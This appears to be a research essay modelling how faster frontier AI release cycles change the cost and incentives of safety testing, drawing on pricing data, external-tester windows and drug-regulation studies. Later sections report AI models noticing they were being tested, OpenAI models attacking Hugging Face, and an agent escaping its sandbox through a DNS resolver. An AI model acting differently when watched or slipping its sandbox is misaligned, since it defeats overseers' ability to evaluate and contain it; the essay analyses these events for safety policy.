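A model can remain on sale after almost everyone has stopped using it. *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-4o accounted for only 0.1% of daily ChatGPT traffic when OpenAI announced its removal from the app, less than six months after GPT-5 came out. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in its API for almost another year. The developer of a consumer app sets the default model, so it can move most users to a new one within days without changing what subscribers pay.

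Customers who choose their own models also switch quickly, though less uniformly. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) cites a study by the model marketplace OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, which tracked groups of users who started using a model at the same time. After five months, between a high single-digit percentage and about 40% of each group still used the model. According to Tunguz, software companies keep roughly 90% of their customers over the same period.

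If users leave at a steady rate and a share s remains after five months, half of them are gone after

5 × ln 2 / ln(1/s) months.

At 40% retention, half the users leave in just under four months, compared with about six weeks at 8%. These figures may exaggerate how fast typical customers move, because OpenRouter makes switching models easy and probably attracts people who like to switch. Losses may also slow once only committed users remain. A user who moves from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 also counts as lost.

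A lower price gives some customers a reason to stay with an older model. According to OODA Loop, GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers may also prefer the old model's output or have trouble switching. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user said the new model was much worse at writing, "especially in humor". Another said their app kept timing out after the change.

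Rivals limit how long a developer can keep charging a high price for a model. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Customers who don't need the latest abilities may therefore find a cheaper alternative to a closed model about four months after its release.

Four to eight months seems a reasonable guess for the commercial lifetime of a flagship released in 2026. The model would attract new customers until its successor arrived two to four months later, then lose most of them over the following few months. A developer could quickly check this by adding up what it billed customers for each model, but outsiders can't. Outsiders also lack comparable figures for 2023 or 2024, so they can tell from user behavior that people switch models quickly, but not whether they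 switch faster than they used to.

### Which measure fits which step

The interval between releases is the right measure for the first step of the argument, because it determines how often developers must redo safety work. It also measures how much time testers have, though for an outside organization that tests several companies' models, the combined release schedule matters more than any one developer's.

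Revenue by model would best show whether models now earn money for fewer months. Without that data, the time a model spends as its developer's flagship is a reasonable substitute for consumer apps, where the developer moves everyone to a new model at once. For API customers, the earning period falls somewhere between time as flagship and time on sale. There is fairly good evidence that time on sale has shortened, but only weak evidence that time as flagship has, except at OpenAI between 2023 and early 2025.

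A calculation of safety's share of revenue must use cost and revenue from the same period. For the cost of testing one Fable point release, the matching revenue is what customers pay for all versions of Fable between that release and the next. Dividing that cost by a full year of Fable revenue would make the share look about five times too small.

The time a model spends at the top of a ranking is a poor guide to its revenue, but it matters for how developers behave. A company that expects a rival to overtake it within seven weeks may feel pressure to launch early, even if its customers would have waited.

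A developer has to maintain a model's safeguards for as long as the model is on sale. In late November 2026, Anthropic listed 16 active models, counting Fable and Mythos versions separately. A company that releases models faster than it withdraws them has more models to monitor at once, even as each one spends less time as the newest.

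## What a shorter lifetime does to costs, delays and incentives

A large developer can afford to repeat its safety work for twice as many models a year, but a small one may not be able to. For either, delaying a finished model's release can cost more in lost revenue than the tests do. A shorter lifetime also weakens the commercial case for finding one more fault in a model that will soon be retired. Fast-growing revenue and testing during training both relieve some of this pressure.

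### Safety work as a share of revenue

Safety work's share of a model's revenue is F / (R × L), where F is the fixed cost per model, R is monthly revenue and L is the commercial lifetime in months. This example again uses $60 million for F, which lies between the middle and high estimates for a single release. It uses $1.5 billion for R, roughly OpenAI's average monthly revenue while GPT-5 was its flagship. The share is then 1% for a four-month lifetime and 2% for a two-month lifetime. If monthly revenue also doubles, to $3 billion, the share for a two-month lifetime falls back to 1%.

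The same change is much more serious for a small developer. If F is $10 million and R is $10 million a month, safety work takes 25% of revenue over a four-month lifetime and 50% over a two-month lifetime. This developer earns 1/150 as much as the large one, but its safety work still costs a sixth as much.

The share rises only if F grows faster than R × L. Sevilla and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was tripling every year. At that rate, and with F unchanged, a four-month lifetime could fall to about six weeks over a year before safety work took a larger share. If F doubled in the same year because the new models needed longer and harder tests, the lifetime could fall only to about 2.7 months. For a small developer with flat sales and an unchanged F, any drop in lifetime raises the share.

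A company can't spend all its revenue on testing, since it also has to pay for the computing that serves its customers. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that this computing took about $4 billion of the $6 billion OpenAI earned during GPT-5's tenure, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. Safety work costing $60 million would be 3% of that profit. Salaries, marketing and administration used up most of the gross profit, so OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for any research and development.

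If the small developer keeps 30% of its revenue after computing costs, it makes $3 million a month. Over four months that comes to $12 million, enough to pay for $10 million of safety work, but over two months it comes to only $6 million. If the model's lifetime is shorter than about 3.3 months, this developer has to find outside money, release less often or test less.

OpenAI's larger problem was the cost of developing the model. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the company spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch, though they caution that such spending can't be cleanly assigned to one model. At $500 million of gross profit a month, OpenAI would have needed ten months to earn that back, but GPT-5 was its flagship for just over four. They compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", which has to pay for itself before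 a rival or a successor makes it obsolete.

On those figures, cutting a model's lifetime from four months to two costs the developer $1 billion in gross profit, and eliminating a $60 million testing budget would recover only 6% of that. Investors may also cover the loss, as they often do for fast-growing companies, and some of the research behind GPT-5 will help later models. Lack of money therefore seems a weak reason for a leading developer to cut safety work, though it is a much better reason for a company with $10 million a month.

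### What a week of waiting costs

Four weeks of testing (20 business days) equals 22% of GPT-5's 127 days as flagship, counting the first and last days, and 57% of the seven-week median lead in Epoch AI's ranking.

A developer's loss from delaying a release depends on what will end the model's time on the market. If a rival will launch a better model on a date the developer can't influence, four weeks of testing cut a seven-week lead to three weeks. If the developer's own next model will replace the current one, and the delay pushes both releases back equally, the current model still gets its full time on the market, only later.

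The cost of delay is easiest to estimate when the end date is fixed. Let g be the increase in monthly revenue that the new model brings, as a fraction of R, and w the delay in months. The lost revenue is

g × R × w.

If a new model adds 10% to revenue of $1.5 billion a month, each week of delay costs about $35 million, and four weeks cost about $140 million. That is more than twice the assumed $60 million for the safety work itself.

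A week of delay costs the same whatever the model's lifetime, because lifetime doesn't appear in this formula. But a shorter lifetime leaves the developer less extra revenue to make up the loss, as the table shows in millions of dollars.

| | 127-day tenure | Seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue with no delay | 630 | 240 |
| Lost to a four-week delay | 140 | 140 |
| Fixed cost of safety work | 60 | 60 |
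| Left over | 430 | 40 |

The table assumes that the extra revenue stops when the tenure or lead ends, which probably understates the seven-week model's revenue, since customers often stay after a rival moves ahead. If the assumption holds, the $40 million left over has to pay for computing and development, and the release probably isn't worth making. The developer could test for less time or start testing earlier. It could also skip this release and put the improvements into the next one, which would save a round of safety work without weakening any tests.

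The result depends heavily on the assumption that a new model adds 10% to revenue. A four-week delay costs about $28 million for a minor update that adds 2%, and about $690 million for a major one that adds 50%. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder, the steps from one leading model to the next have become smaller as well as more frequent. If smaller steps bring in less new revenue, faster turnover may reduce the cost of each delay.

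The $140 million is also revenue rather than profit. At a gross margin of 30%, a four-week delay costs about $42 million in profit, which is less than the safety work costs. However, the formula leaves out customers who switch to a rival during the delay and never return. Milling (1990), in *Time*, warned that even short delays could sharply reduce the overall profits of high-technology firms, whose products were selling for ever shorter periods. But AI customers seem to switch models easily, so a developer may also find it easier to win back those it loses.

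Testing during training can remove much of this cost, because a developer loses revenue only while a finished model waits. If testers can do three of the four weeks' work on snapshots while training continues, the delay shrinks to one week and costs about $35 million. Even if the extra tests raised F by $20 million, the developer would still save about $85 million overall.

Some tests still have to wait for the final model. If they find a serious fault, the developer needs time to fix it and test again. Earlier testing makes such a late discovery less likely but can't rule it out, and it competes with the training run for chips and staff.

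When delays are expensive, developers have a reason to skip tests, but also a reason to pay for faster ones. If a week of delay costs $35 million, a company should be willing to spend up to that amount on extra testers and computing power to finish testing a week sooner. Its choice between skipping tests and speeding them up depends partly on whether anyone outside the company would notice a missing test.

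Getting to market first isn't always the most profitable choice, even for a company that ignores safety. Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho (1996), in *New Product Development*, describe two schools of thought. One favors small improvements and quick launches, and companies including General Electric and Hewlett Packard adopted time to market as their main measure of product development. The other emphasizes how well the product works. For the second view, the paper cites Zirger and Maidique, who studied 330 new electronics products and found that performance and value to customers significantly affected profits.

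*New product development*, by Cohen and his coauthors, models the tradeoff between launching early and improving the product. In the model, the best launch date depends on the size of the market, profit margins, the quality of the rival product, and how long the window of opportunity stays open. The paper also warns that trying to break even as quickly as possible can be a mistake. Some safety faults are also performance faults. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, that customer will not value having received it four weeks early.

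### How much additional effort pays

Once a developer has decided to release a model, it pays F whether or not it looks for one more fault. How thorough it should be therefore depends on how much the additional search costs and how much it saves, not on the size of F.

A simple model shows how a shorter lifetime affects that choice. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data from AI companies. Let e be the developer's safety effort on one model beyond the fixed minimum, in millions of dollars. Let b(e) be the benefit of that effort in each month of sales, such as accidents, lawsuits and lost customers avoided. The benefit grows with effort, but by less and less. The developer chooses e to maximize

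L × b(e) − e.

Subtracting F from this expression lowers profit by the same amount at every level of effort, so it leaves the best level unchanged. That level is where the last dollar of effort brings back exactly one dollar over the model's lifetime:

b′(e) = 1 / L.

Here b′(e) is the monthly benefit of one more dollar of effort. With a lifetime of four months, the developer stops when another dollar would save only 25 cents a month. With a lifetime of two months, it stops at 50 cents a month. Because the easy gains come first, it reaches the higher threshold with less effort per model.

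But the developer is also releasing more models. Whether its effort over a whole year falls depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Three curves, with β as a constant that sets the size of the benefit, give three different answers:

- If b(e) = 2β√e, then b′(e) = β/√e and the best effort is e = β²L². Effort per month is e/L = β²L, which falls as lifetimes shrink.
- If b(e) = β ln e, then b′(e) = β/e and the best effort is e = βL. Effort per month is β, whatever the lifetime.
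- If b(e) = −β/e, then b′(e) = β/e² and the best effort is e = √(βL). Effort per month is √(β/L), which rises as lifetimes shrink.

The next table uses a different β for each curve, chosen so that the developer spends $40 million on a model that lasts four months. All amounts are in millions of dollars, and each model replaces the last with no gap or overlap.

| Monthly benefit | Per model, L = 4 | Per model, L = 2 | Per year, L = 4 | Per year, L = 2 |
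|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2β√e | 40 | 10 | 120 | 60 |
| β ln e | 40 | 20 | 120 | 120 |
| −β/e | 40 | 28 | 120 | 170 |

More generally, as lifetimes shorten, yearly effort falls if a 1% increase in effort reduces the payoff from the next dollar by less than 1%, and rises if the reduction is more than 1%.

The term −β/e means that faults cost the developer β/e a month, so doubling the effort halves the loss. Testing for rare failures works a little like this, since a tester who collects twice as many clean answers can rule out a failure rate half as high. Red-teaming may follow a different curve, but no developer seems to have published the data needed to check, such as the number and severity of faults found in each additional week of testing.

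On all three curves, though, the developer puts less effort into each model. Halving the lifetime reduces effort per model by 75% on the first curve and by less than 30% on the last.

Growth in usage can cancel the drop. If a model has twice as many users, its faults may do twice as much damage each month, which doubles the monthly benefit of preventing them. When usage doubles as the lifetime halves, L × b(e) and the best effort per model stay the same. Fast growth therefore supports both the incentive to test and the ability to pay for testing.

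Launch delays can reduce safety effort more than shorter lifetimes do. Assume that every $60 million of safety work also delays the launch by four weeks, losing the developer $140 million in revenue. Each dollar of effort then costs the developer $3.33, so it stops adding effort when b′(e) = 3.33/L. On the logarithmic curve, its effort on a four-month model drops from $40 million to $12 million. Halving the lifetime with no testing delay would reduce effort by less. For a company in this position, moving tests into the training period would do more for safety than keeping each model on sale for longer.

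Faster turnover makes it more attractive to spend on things that can be reused across models. A tool that saves $3 million per model saves $9 million a year if a developer releases a model every four months and $18 million if it releases one every two, as long as the tool doesn't become obsolete sooner. Developers therefore have a reason to spend less on individual models and more on shared tools, data and methods. An outsider who sees spending per model fall might mistake this shift for neglect.

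F does affect whether a release is worth making. If the small developer's next update would add 10% to its revenue of $10 million a month, the update would bring in $2 million over two months, too little to justify spending $10 million on safety work for it. The developer could save up its improvements for one larger release, or decide that a minor update doesn't need the full set of tests. A high fixed cost therefore slows releases only if the company can't easily avoid paying it.

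### Harms that others pay for

So far the model includes only the developer's own losses. Much of the damage from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people, who may never be able to win compensation in court. If the developer pays for a quarter of the damage, then on the logarithmic curve it makes a quarter of the effort that would be best for society. That is a serious shortfall, but shorter lifetimes do not make it proportionally worse, since the fraction is the same whether the lifetime is four months or two.

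It would be sensible to test each model somewhat less if a model could do no harm after its developer withdrew it and the next model didn't inherit its faults.

Some harms last much longer than the sales do. A person who learned from a model how to make a weapon still knows how after the model has gone, and a thief who copied its weights can go on using them. Suppose a model's faults go on doing damage at the same rate for 12 months after it stops earning money, and the developer ignores those months. The best effort for society is where b′(e) = 1/(L + 12), while the developer still stops at 1/L. On the logarithmic curve, the developer's effort as a share of the best effort is

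L / (L + 12).

When harm is lasting, cutting a model's lifetime from four months to two lowers the best safety spending for society only slightly, from $160 million per model to $140 million. The developer halves its own spending, from $40 million to $20 million, so its share of the best amount falls from 25% to 14%. Lasting harm is therefore the clearest case in which a shorter lifetime makes a company do a smaller share of the safety work the public needs.

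The developer's own losses may also outlast the model, because a scandal over one model could drive customers away from the company's next one. A developer that expects a serious fault to hurt its business for a further 12 months would use L + 12 in its own calculation. Halving the lifetime from four months to two would then reduce its effort per model by only an eighth.

*Move Fast and Break Things?* examined how quickly firms released new versions of their LED bulbs in the US between 2010 and 2017. It found some evidence that established firms with more recognizable brands won greater market acceptance when they slowed down. Slowing down also seemed to work better for firms that were trying to gain legitimacy by engaging with regulators. Speed was slightly more useful to firms with more experience as pioneers, and it could help in parts of the market where the technology was less certain.

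OpenAI and Anthropic fit both descriptions, since they have famous names and deal constantly with governments but also work with very uncertain technology. Light bulbs are much easier to judge than AI models, so a bulb maker's reputation may depend more directly on the quality of its products.

### The acceleration trap

Companies may not slow down by themselves, even if short product cycles are expensive. C. F. von Braun's *The Innovation War* (1997) explains why. Von Braun likened corporate research and development to an arms race and called the danger of ever-shorter product cycles the "acceleration trap". According to the bookseller InformIT's page on the book, he argued that rapid cycles often pull products away from what customers need and can threaten a company's survival. The book includes cases in which customers could not accept new products as fast as companies delivered them.

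*Time-based Innovation Strategy Game*, by Stamboulis, Adamides and colleagues, explains why rival companies keep launching products quickly even when they have good reasons to slow down. A company that launches products faster has less time to recover its investment in each one. It also has to spend more to speed up development, and some customers may put off buying because they expect something better soon. But if one company slows down alone, its rival takes a significant part of the market, so neither does.

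In an invented example, two AI developers each release a model every four months and make $500 million a month in gross profit. One switches to a release every two months and takes a tenth of the other's profit, which is $50 million a month or $600 million a year. The switch requires three more releases a year, so it pays if each costs less than $200 million. The other developer then does the same and wins its customers back. Both make $500 million a month again, but each must now develop and test six models a year instead of three. Neither can return to the old schedule alone without losing $50 million a month.

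The cost of safety work affects whether the race starts. If each additional release costs $150 million to develop and $60 million to make safe, the total is $210 million and speeding up is unprofitable. If the developer can do the safety work for $40 million, the total falls to $190 million and speeding up becomes profitable. A fixed safety cost therefore discourages racing when companies can't avoid it, but companies that can cut it will be tempted to. Better tools that lower the cost without weakening the tests would also make speeding up profitable, and in that case the public would get more models, each tested as well as before.

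Stamboulis and colleagues built a computer simulation of two firms competing over six years, with makers of PC microprocessors in mind. The firms differed in how often they launched products, how much each product improved on the last, their profit margins and their advertising. In some circumstances the later entrant did well because customers switched to its better product. The team did not test this result against the records of real chip companies.

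Such an escape also works only if customers can see what the slower company did with the time. They can compare two models' coding scores within hours of a launch, but they can't easily tell that one developer spent three more weeks looking for ways to misuse its model. A developer may therefore profit from delaying a launch to improve performance, but not from delaying it to improve safety tests.

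### Long cancer trials under a fixed patent term

Medicine provides stronger evidence that companies respond to a short earning period. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, studied cancer treatments, which companies have to test in clinical trials before they can sell them. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before trials begin, so every year of testing removes a year of protected sales. Without the extensions that some drugs receive, a three-year trial leaves 17 protected years and an 18-year trial leaves two.

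A trial's length depends largely on how long patients live, because regulators usually want evidence that a drug extends life. Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One tested a treatment for cancer that had spread. It followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took three years. The other tested a treatment for localized cancer. It followed patients for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years. A private company paid for the short trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

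Their theory resembles the share formula. A company goes ahead with a drug if

EML × π ≥ c,

where c is the cost of bringing the drug to market, π is the yearly profit while the patent lasts, and EML is the "effective monopoly life". The last of these is the expected number of protected years of sales, with later years counting for less:

EML = p × [(ηδ)^T − (ηδ)^P] / (1 − ηδ).

In this formula, p is the chance that the trial succeeds, T is the length of the trial and P is the length of the patent, both in years. The factor δ reduces the value of each later year, because people prefer benefits sooner and because a better drug may arrive. The factor η is below 1 if companies are more impatient than society. A longer trial leaves the company less time to earn back c before the patent expires. Patients go on benefiting afterwards, so society loses less from a long trial than the company does.

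The data fit this account. In records of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011, Budish and colleagues found nearly 12,000 trials open to patients whose cancer had spread, about 10% of whom survive five years, and just over 6,000 for patients with localized cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long. More than 17,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had returned, and only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

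Those counts could simply mean that early cancers offer scientists fewer promising ideas. Budish and colleagues tested this by looking at cancers for which regulators accept a quicker measure than survival. Among these cancers, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials, which suggests that the length of trials was discouraging research. They also found that both private and public funders supported fewer trials where patients lived longer, but the drop was significantly steeper for privately funded trials. The researchers estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays. The study can't separate the effect of the patent term from that of companies' impatience.

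A rival's launch can limit how long a frontier model has to earn money, much as patent expiry does for a drug. If a developer spends four weeks of a seven-week window on testing, it loses more than half of that window, just as a drug company loses patent years to a trial. The cancer study makes it more believable that companies respond when testing shortens the time they have to earn.

The comparison is weaker on whether that response harms the public. A drug is still useful after its patent ends and the company stops profiting from it, but an AI model loses most of its usefulness when a better one replaces it. In the theory of Budish and colleagues, a better product reduces the old one's benefit to society as well as to the company. The two benefits would fall in proportion if patents never expired and companies were no more impatient than society. In that case, a short lifetime is a problem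 mainly where damage continues after the model is gone.

Regulators don't let a drug company sell a cancer treatment after half a trial, so the company gives up on drugs that would take too long to test. An AI developer can usually shorten its tests and still launch. The cancer data therefore include companies that dropped products, but none that tested less and sold anyway.

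## What developers have done as releases sped up

No developer publishes how many hours of safety work each model received, so outsiders can't directly measure whether effort per model has fallen. They can see how long independent testers had with a model, what its developer wrote about it, and whether the developer held it back. Outside testers usually get days rather than weeks, and some already got only days in 2024, before Anthropic's releases sped up. But OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted expensive delays for safety in the second half of 2026.

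### How long outside testers get

Some system cards say how long an outside organization spent on the model, and METR's own reports often give the dates of its work. The table's figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who used an AI model to help gather them from these documents and then spot-checked them.

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time before release |
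|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Not stated; recruiting began about seven months before |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
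| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" in METR's report |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
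| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

The figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 measure different things. The 2.5 months for GPT-4o is the length of a whole red-teaming campaign before release, in which people tried successive snapshots of the model. The seven days for GPT-4.5 is how long one organization had with one snapshot. Much of the apparent 90% drop in outside testing over nine months may come from this difference in what was measured.

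Comparing how long one tester had with one developer's models is fairer. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview, seven with GPT-4.5, about three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had more time with OpenAI's models in mid-2025 than in late 2024, even though OpenAI released five models in the six months or so before GPT-5.

Anthropic's record is less encouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic described as "fairly short notice". The institute had eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6, the first of Anthropic's 12 launches between February and November 2026. But the US government's testing center, CAISI, had a week with each Opus model, so Anthropic did not shorten every testing period.

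Five testing windows for METR and three for the UK institute are too few to establish a trend, and the list covers only models for which someone published a duration. Testers may have had more time with other models, or none.

The evidence that evaluation windows are short is stronger than the evidence that they are shrinking. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR first received a version of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, 20 business days before the release, but its evaluation took only three weeks. Every other window in the table with an exact length is shorter than 20 business days, and the UK institute's time with Opus 4.6 was less than a sixth of that.

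The list ends in April 2026. In July, testers told Axios that they sometimes got days instead of weeks for testing, but they gave no figures for particular models, and people who want more access have a reason to complain. Still, their account is consistent with the Opus 4.6 figure, and they know about tests that never appear in a system card.

Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, blamed short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks on the testers' weak position. He told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". If he is right, slower releases would not give testers more time unless developers chose to share it.

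### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, which looks for deception and similar behavior in AI models, received a first snapshot of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on February 5. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than those dates imply.

According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found no striking misbehavior in its early tests, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Its good conduct was therefore weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere. To learn more, Apollo would have had to develop new experiments, which it expected to take a significant amount of time, and it "decided to not provide any formal assessment".

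Anthropic released the model based on its own tests and the government institutes' results. It deserves some credit for disclosing the gap, since few readers would have noticed if the card had not mentioned Apollo. But a developer that required an outside alignment assessment before release would have had to wait.

The short testing window and the difficulty of disguising tests both contributed here. If Apollo needed, say, six weeks to build experiments that the model would not recognize as tests, a yearly release schedule would have accommodated that much more easily than Anthropic's 2026 schedule did. Apollo might have failed even with more time, because nobody yet has a dependable way to disguise a test from a model that checks whether it is being tested. Apollo could reuse the new experiments on later models, but only until those models learned to recognize them.

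### Other reasons for short windows

Pressure to release quickly is only one possible cause. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list leaks, demands on staff and longer tests' interference with release schedules as drawbacks for developers. They also found that access had improved in some ways. For example, some testers could now read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

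Developers have good reason to fear leaks. A tester with access to the probabilities a model assigns to each word can sometimes work out its size and parts of its design. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, and an organization that tests models for several developers could accidentally pass one company's methods to another. These risks help explain why developers limit the depth of testers' access, but they are a weaker explanation for giving testers only a week, since a week is long enough to steal something. Launch secrecy may be a bigger reason for the short testing period, because each extra week gives outsiders more time to reveal that an unannounced model exists. Charnock and colleagues think developers can handle most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and secure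 rooms for reading documents.

Developers also have to find staff to set up testers' access, supervise them and answer their questions. Faster releases make the shortage of these staff worse even if nobody has decided to spend less on safety, because the same people have to support more launches.

Outside testers are short of people too. A team that spent four weeks on each of Anthropic's 12 launches between February 5 and November 9, 2026 would have needed 48 weeks in a period of less than 40, with no time for other companies' models. The week in September when four companies released five models would have strained the team even more. Testers in this position might accept eight days with a model because another was waiting. Total outside testing could then rise while each model got less of it.

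Limits on computing reduce how much testing fits in a short window. A tester who needs 30,000 answers to rule out a rare fault and can collect 2,000 a day needs 15 days, more than twice a seven-day window. The developer could cut that to three days by allowing 10,000 answers a day. It might decline because the chips are busy training the next model or serving customers, so the limit depends partly on the developer's priorities.

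Some short testing periods may be reasonable. Charnock and colleagues say that basic access might suit a minor update, while a model with much greater abilities calls for more access and information. Three days could be enough to test a model that barely differs from its predecessor, but a tester usually has to do some of the testing to learn how much it differs.

The pace of releases therefore probably contributes to short testing windows through both staff shortages and developers' eagerness to launch. OpenAI's record with METR is the best reason to doubt that pace alone determines how long the windows are.

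### Drug reviews under a deadline

Short windows do harm only if testers would have found something important with more time. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI models, but researchers have studied a similar question in medicine.

Under a 1992 US law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency aims to decide most applications by a deadline. The usual deadlines were six months for priority drugs and ten or twelve months for others. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

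| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of the other drugs left the market for safety reasons, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 10% of the deadline drugs did. The confidence intervals are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn, so the true effect could be modest or very large. FDA staff also disputed the data and analysis in a letter to the same journal.

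Deadline pressure seems a plausible explanation for at least part of the difference. Difficult applications may take longer and so end up near the deadline, which would make those drugs look riskier even if nobody hurried. But the hardest cases should tend to run past the deadline, and those drugs are in the comparison group.

The study compares reviews that finished just before a deadline with reviews that finished at other times, not short reviews with long ones. It is most relevant to a developer that announces a launch date before it has its test results, because the people reading those results face much the same pressure as an FDA reviewer in the final weeks before a deadline. However, an AI developer sets its own launch date and can move it. It also has more to lose from a delay than a government reviewer does, because it loses sales.

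### System cards

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra had about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards. That is about 70 pages at 400 words a page, while Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 had more than 200. Not all of Anthropic's card is about safety, and some companies write more than others, so the difference in length doesn't show that Anthropic did three times as much safety work.

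A company can also publish a very long document that leaves out the most important results. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive admitting, about the company's own cards and risk reports, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball, who grades companies on their documentation, argues that a long document is not necessarily a complete one. Length is also becoming a worse measure of effort, because an AI model can now draft a hundred pages with very little human effort.

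OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, so the first users had no safety results to read. When a card is missing, outsiders can't check whether the safety tests were done.

Both cases came before Anthropic's busy 2026, and faster releases have not ended documentation. Free Systems has a card for GPT-5 and each of the seven OpenAI models that followed it, through Astra. OpenAI kept publishing the cards, though it could have reduced the work behind each one without anyone noticing.

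### OpenAI's two pauses

Developers have sometimes put safety ahead of speed, and the clearest evidence comes from the summer and fall of 2026. After discovering on July 20 that its models were attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research systems for any work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It restarted each kind of work only after checking it.

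OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In August it said its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. OpenAI described these measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

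OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On August 7, it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its Astra model, the level at which its safety policy required stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand its testing and slow Astra's development until those safeguards were ready. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety.

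Some of the extra work will continue. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal use it considered riskiest, but extended it to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If a training run used $50 million of such computing, monitoring it would cost about $10 million more, however short the model's commercial lifetime.

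The new safeguards failed within about a month. On September 20, an OpenAI agent working on a search task found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. The agent was supposed to have no internet access, but it used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company had stopped running its most capable models and would not resume until it had closed the gap and tested the fix by attacking the system again.

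On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would add a fixed cost to each model before anyone had tested the finished product.

OpenAI would not have done all this if it cared only about launch dates, but the effect on customers was small. It released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown and about nine weeks at most after GPT-5.6 Sol, so the delay is barely noticeable in its release schedule. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or staging some releases but neither was stopping.

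OpenAI also acted after its models broke into another company's systems. A developer can react strongly to a public failure and still cut back on routine tests that rarely find anything. The pauses are better evidence that OpenAI will accept delays to fix a known danger than that it will keep looking for unknown ones.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic also slowed down, but Amodei (2026) said no incident had prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November 30, 2026, he called for new laws to slow AI development and described steps the company had already taken. One was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while it improved the alignment of its models and the security of their weights. The company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

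Another step bears more directly on finished models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had recently paused general releases of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The squeeze argument predicts that a developer in this position would be tempted to launch anyway, but Anthropic chose to wait. It also limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing.

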